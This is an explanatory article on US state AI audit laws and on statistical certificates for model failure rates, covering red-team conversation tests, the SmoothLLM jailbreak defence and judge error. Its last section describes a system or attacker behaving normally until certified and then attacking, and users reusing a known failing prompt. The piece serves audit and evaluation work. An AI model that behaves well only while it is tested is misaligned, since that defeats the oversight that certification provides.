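Several American states have recently passed laws on independent audits of AI. Their audit provisions don't set a minimum safety score or require auditors to repeat a test, so they leave developers, auditors and standards bodies to choose the pass mark and the number of runs.

California enacted two of these laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and designated organisations must summarise their standards and methods in a yearly report. Two organisations could therefore propose different prompts, judges and pass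 marks, and reach different verdicts on the same model. The agency could reduce this risk through its designation criteria, since it must consider existing standards and consult working groups when it writes them.

An early draft of the bill would have given verdicts much more legal weight. Under that draft, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified models as safe. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. A difference of a few prompts near a pass mark could therefore have decided who had to prove what in a lawsuit.

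The enacted law contains no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", and the law does not require developers to have an audit. Both changes make an unstable verdict matter less. A court can ask how many times the auditor ran a test and how close the result was to the pass mark. Those details would have been less important if certification alone had created a presumption.

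The second Californian law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first join a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. They must also describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods.

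That last duty is the closest either Californian law comes to addressing flips. An auditor who claims that a refusal test is reliable would need to give some basis for the claim, and repeated runs are an obvious one. But the law does not specify what counts as an adequate basis, and an auditor who makes no claim about reliability does not need to give one.

Audit reports must also give the results, the documents needed to support them, and the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence. A careful auditor could report under these headings that a model passed by a quarter of a point in a single run. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator might be able to check individual answers if the auditor saved them.

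Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses several numerical limits to define which companies and harms it covers. For instance, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. But each developer sets its own thresholds for judging a model. It must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.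 The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for the framework and its publication.

An auditor could thus approve a developer whose own threshold rests on one run of one test, provided the developer had described that procedure and followed it. These thresholds also concern a model's capabilities, not how reliably it refuses. Refusals become relevant when a developer relies on them as a safeguard, because the framework must also cover how third parties assess whether safeguards work.

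The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that ran a test for such a risk ten times and published only the one pass would arguably risk breaking this rule. It is uncertain whether a court would consider it misleading to leave out the number of runs.

Leaving numbers out of these laws is defensible. A fixed minimum such as 95% would mean little unless the law also fixed the prompts, the judge and the treatment of partial compliance. If the prompts were public, developers would train on them and the test would soon lose its value. A duty to report the number of runs and the spread of the results would avoid these problems, because it would apply to any test. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects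 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", and the article describes the Californian laws as a first step towards later audit requirements.

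## Certificates that state a probability of error

An auditor can report more than a pass or a fail by certifying that a model's failure probability is below some limit, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions. For example, the auditor might certify with 95% confidence that a model gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of requests of a certain kind.

### From a count of failures to an upper limit

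The tester chooses a distribution of prompts, which is a rule for drawing them at random, such as picking from a log of user requests. The tester then draws n prompts independently, collects one answer to each, has a judge label the answers, and counts the failures, k.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, turns this count into an upper limit on the failure probability. The limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

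Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same bound, written as a quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, to limit how often a safety filter misses an attack.

With no failures, the equation reduces to (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If 300 draws produce no failures, the limit is 0.99%. The table shows roughly how many draws a tester needs to reach lower limits at 95% confidence.

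| Failures seen | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Each failure also raises the number of runs required under looser standards. To certify with 90% confidence that a control program's failure rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

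The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time should get a 1% certificate no more than 5% of the time. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test from 299 draws to 473, the model's chance of getting the certificate rises to 7.6%. Some bounds, such as the one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), remain valid no matter when the tester stops, but they are wider.

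Public safety tests are too small to support strict limits on a model's failure rate. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 73% chance of a perfect score on a test with 313 prompts and a 59% chance on one with 520. The largest test in that review has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it supports an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate.

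Sampling alone is impractical for much rarer failures, because a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion draws without a failure. Splitting a failure into stages can reduce this number, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies this established technique to agents. If an agent must go wrong at three successive stages to cause harm, and the tester can show that each has a probability below 5% given the earlier ones, the overall probability is below one in 8,000. With no failures, this takes about 80 draws per stage, or 240 in total, compared with about 24,000 for a direct test. But the tester must be able to start the agent at each intermediate stage, in situations typical of those it would reach, and a single refusal has no obvious stages.

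### Why random flips fit easily

This calculation needs no adjustment for random flips. Each draw uses a new prompt and a new answer, so its chance of failure is the average of p over the distribution of prompts. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution with that average as the failure probability, however much p varies between prompts.

However, the certificate cannot show how failures are spread across prompts. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts is as likely to get a certificate as one that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, although repeated attempts are much riskier with the second.

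Many tests send each prompt on a fixed list once instead of drawing prompts at random. If there are no failures, the limit still holds for the average failure probability over the list, because for a given average, a clean result is most likely when every prompt has the same p, as the formula assumes. The limit does not cover prompts outside the list.

### Repeats of one prompt

A tester who has only 100 prompts might send each one ten times and count 1,000 draws. That would be wrong, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. If N answers come in groups of B, they carry about as much information as

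N / (1 + (B−1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With ρ = 0.8, the 1,000 answers are worth 1,000/8.2, or about 122 independent draws. If none fails, the limit is about 2.4%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent draws would support. Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 prompts could never be worth more than 100/0.8, or 125 draws.

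The correlation is closely related to the flip probability. If F is the average flip probability and p̄ the average compliance probability,

ρ = 1 − F / (2p̄(1−p̄))

A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that two answers to the same prompt disagree a fifth as often as answers to two prompts drawn at random. The Beta distribution that roughly fits Broadwater and Broadwater's results for Qwen 2.5 7B implies a correlation of about 0.63. At that value, their 28,470 answers, at five per prompt, would provide about as much information as 8,100 independent ones. Repeating a prompt adds less information when a model's refusals are steadier.

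The correction is only approximate for rare failures, and ρ cannot be estimated from a test without failures. It is safer to treat each prompt as one draw and count it as failed if any of its ten answers fails. If none of a hundred prompts fails, the chance of at least one failure in ten answers has a limit of 3.0%. This limit is higher than 2.4%, but the guarantee is stronger because it covers all ten answers.

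Asking a judge to label an answer repeatedly has the same weakness. Repeats average out the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the method to whole conversations. For each of 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, language models generated a pool of 100 related questions. Each draw is a conversation of five questions chosen at random from the pool under one of four sets of rules. It counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges the outcome catastrophic.

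The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and set of rules, and calculated a two-sided 95% interval. The table gives each model's median lower and upper limits under the rules that produced its highest failure rate.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
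| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% to 48.8% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4% to 82.1% | 65.2% to 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 72.1% to 93.5% |

The results are much better evidence of danger than of safety. A lower limit of 72% leaves little doubt that DeepSeek-R1 often fails in these conversations, provided the judge is roughly right. But even a model that never failed in 50 draws would have an upper limit of 7.1%, which is hardly reassuring for catastrophic answers. Wang and colleagues chose 50 draws because the intervals seemed to stabilise there, but more draws would narrow them further. At a failure rate of 50%, the interval's width falls from 29 percentage points with 50 draws to 20 with 100.

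The certificates also depend heavily on how the conversations are drawn. For Claude Sonnet 4 in cybercrime, with the same judge and scenarios, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% under one set of sampling rules and 19.5% to 46.7% under two others. Neither result is wrong, but a buyer who saw only the lower one would be misled.

The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately. The study has 1,632 combinations of model, scenario and rules, so about 80 of the intervals could miss the true rate even if everything worked as intended. The interval for whichever scenario looks safest is therefore likely to be too favourable.

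Wang and colleagues also compared the certificates with ordinary tests. For DeepSeek-R1, the certificate's lower limit was more than 5 points above the failure rate for single questions in 157 of the 160 cybercrime combinations. It was more than 5 points above the failure rate for fixed conversations built from the same questions in only 22. Testing whole conversations therefore seems to reveal most of the additional risk, and a fixed set of conversations would also have found much of it.

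### Lumos

Wang and colleagues had to write special software for their distributions. Lumos, a programming language that appeared in December 2025, lets testers describe such distributions in short programs. A tester lists the possible elements of a prompt and the links between them as a graph. The program draws part of the graph at random, turns it into a prompt, gets the model's answer and calls a judge to assess it. It repeats this as many times as the tester asks, then computes the limits. The developers rewrote some of Wang and colleagues' conversation tests in Lumos, as well as earlier tests of social bias and medical knowledge.

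Lumos requires every draw to be independent and to come from the same distribution. A judge must therefore start afresh for each answer, and its behaviour must not change during the test. If a provider updated a commercial judge halfway through, that would break the second condition, and the tester might not notice.

The main new tests concern driving, not refusals. Two small models that read images, LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, answered questions about simulated road scenes at temperature 0. The table shows the 95% limits on the probability of a correct answer.

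| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
| Must the car stop? | LLaVA | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| Must the car stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58% to 73% | 48% to 63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76% to 88% | 81% to 91% |

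(The developers report 200 draws per test, but they also report 83.2% correct answers for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather, which is impossible with 200 draws. The figures for right turns would fit 250.)

The developers emphasise that Qwen2-VL was wrong about right turns in heavy rain at least 90% of the time, and they call its answers unsafe. But the road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. In the example they print, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility, which is excessive caution, much like refusing a harmless request. The statistics are sound, but they do not show whether the specification defines failure correctly. The results also do not show that rain makes the models worse in general, since it improved both models' answers about stopping.

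In another Lumos test, the developers asked two small language models for private email addresses. For each prompt, a separate program computed limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private, taking every possible answer into account. Over ten tests with 50 prompts each, the limits averaged 39% to 90% for Llama 3.2 3B and 52% to 76% for Qwen 3 4B. When the developers instead sampled one answer per prompt using each model's default settings, the limits were 94% to 99% for both models.

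These ranges do not overlap. The developers explain that the second method covers only the answers that the default settings produce. A certificate for one way of sampling answers can therefore be far too optimistic for another. But the lower limits are low partly because the sample is small. Lumos used a more general bound than Clopper–Pearson for averages of this kind, and with 50 prompts the lower limit from that bound cannot exceed 79%, even if no prompt ever leaks an address.

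### A guarantee with a doubtful assumption

Some certificates depend on an assumption about attacks. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that sends the model several copies of a prompt, each with random changes to its characters, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. Its certificate gives the probability that the defence works, assuming that an attack always fails when at least k of its characters have changed.

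Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed but did not drop to zero. Their fitted curves for Llama 2 level off at 1.3% for one kind of change and 4.3% for another. They therefore derive a new certificate from a weaker assumption, which allows an altered attack to succeed with a probability of up to ε.

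The new assumption is more realistic, but the certificate requires ε to hold for each attack, and the fitted curves only describe averages over many attacks. Suppose altered attacks succeed 5% of the time on average. If every attack has the same 5% chance, an attack will almost never succeed on a majority of ten altered copies. But if one attack in 20 always succeeds after alteration and the rest never do, the defence fails 5% of the time however many copies it sends.

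### Judge error

A certificate limits how often the judge reports a failure, which can differ from how often the model fails. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to convert one into the other. If the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of acceptable answers, a model with a true failure rate of α is flagged at a rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

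If a judge misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, a model that fails 1.6% of the time will be flagged 0.8% of the time. With enough draws, the model will be wrongly certified as failing at most 1% of the time.

Feng and colleagues use a smaller set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge flags failures and how often it flags acceptable answers. They then lower the flag rate a model needs to pass, to allow for errors in those estimates. This protects against undeserved certificates, but it can require many human labels when the limit on failures is strict. Suppose the limit is 1%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 2% of acceptable answers, and people have labelled 600 answers, six of them failures. Even with 10,000 further answers labelled by the judge, the model would have to be flagged less than about 1.9% of the time. A model that never fails would be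 flagged about 2% of the time, so it would usually be denied the certificate. If people instead labelled 600 of that model's answers and found no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.5%, which is within the limit. The method is more useful for looser limits, such as the 25% in Feng and colleagues' main illustration.

The human labels also have to come from the model and prompts under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges become less accurate when the attack, the model or the type of harm changes, and in some cases do little better than chance.

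### When the conditions change

A certificate applies only to the conditions under which the tester made the draws. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists the model, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts, and says that a tester must recompute the certificate if any of them changes. The list should also include the server, because its load can change the model's answers.

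A limit on a model's error rate can fail badly on new prompts. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used one set of factual questions to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep a model's error rate below 20%, then applied them to another set. The error rate exceeded the limit by 1 percentage point for Qwen 2.5 14B and by about 30 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. The excess may be different for refusals.

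Users can also change the distribution deliberately. A model that always fails on one prompt in 200 can still meet a 1% limit, and a user who finds such a prompt can send it every time. Drawing more prompts from the same distribution would make the limit more precise but would not protect against this user.

An attacker who knows about the certificate can imitate normal behaviour until it is issued and then begin the attack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers this strategy against systems that a tester monitors over time. Earlier certification leaves the attacker more time. In its experiments with simulated robots and a software agent, stricter rules prevented certification during attacks, but they also prevented it when there was no attack.
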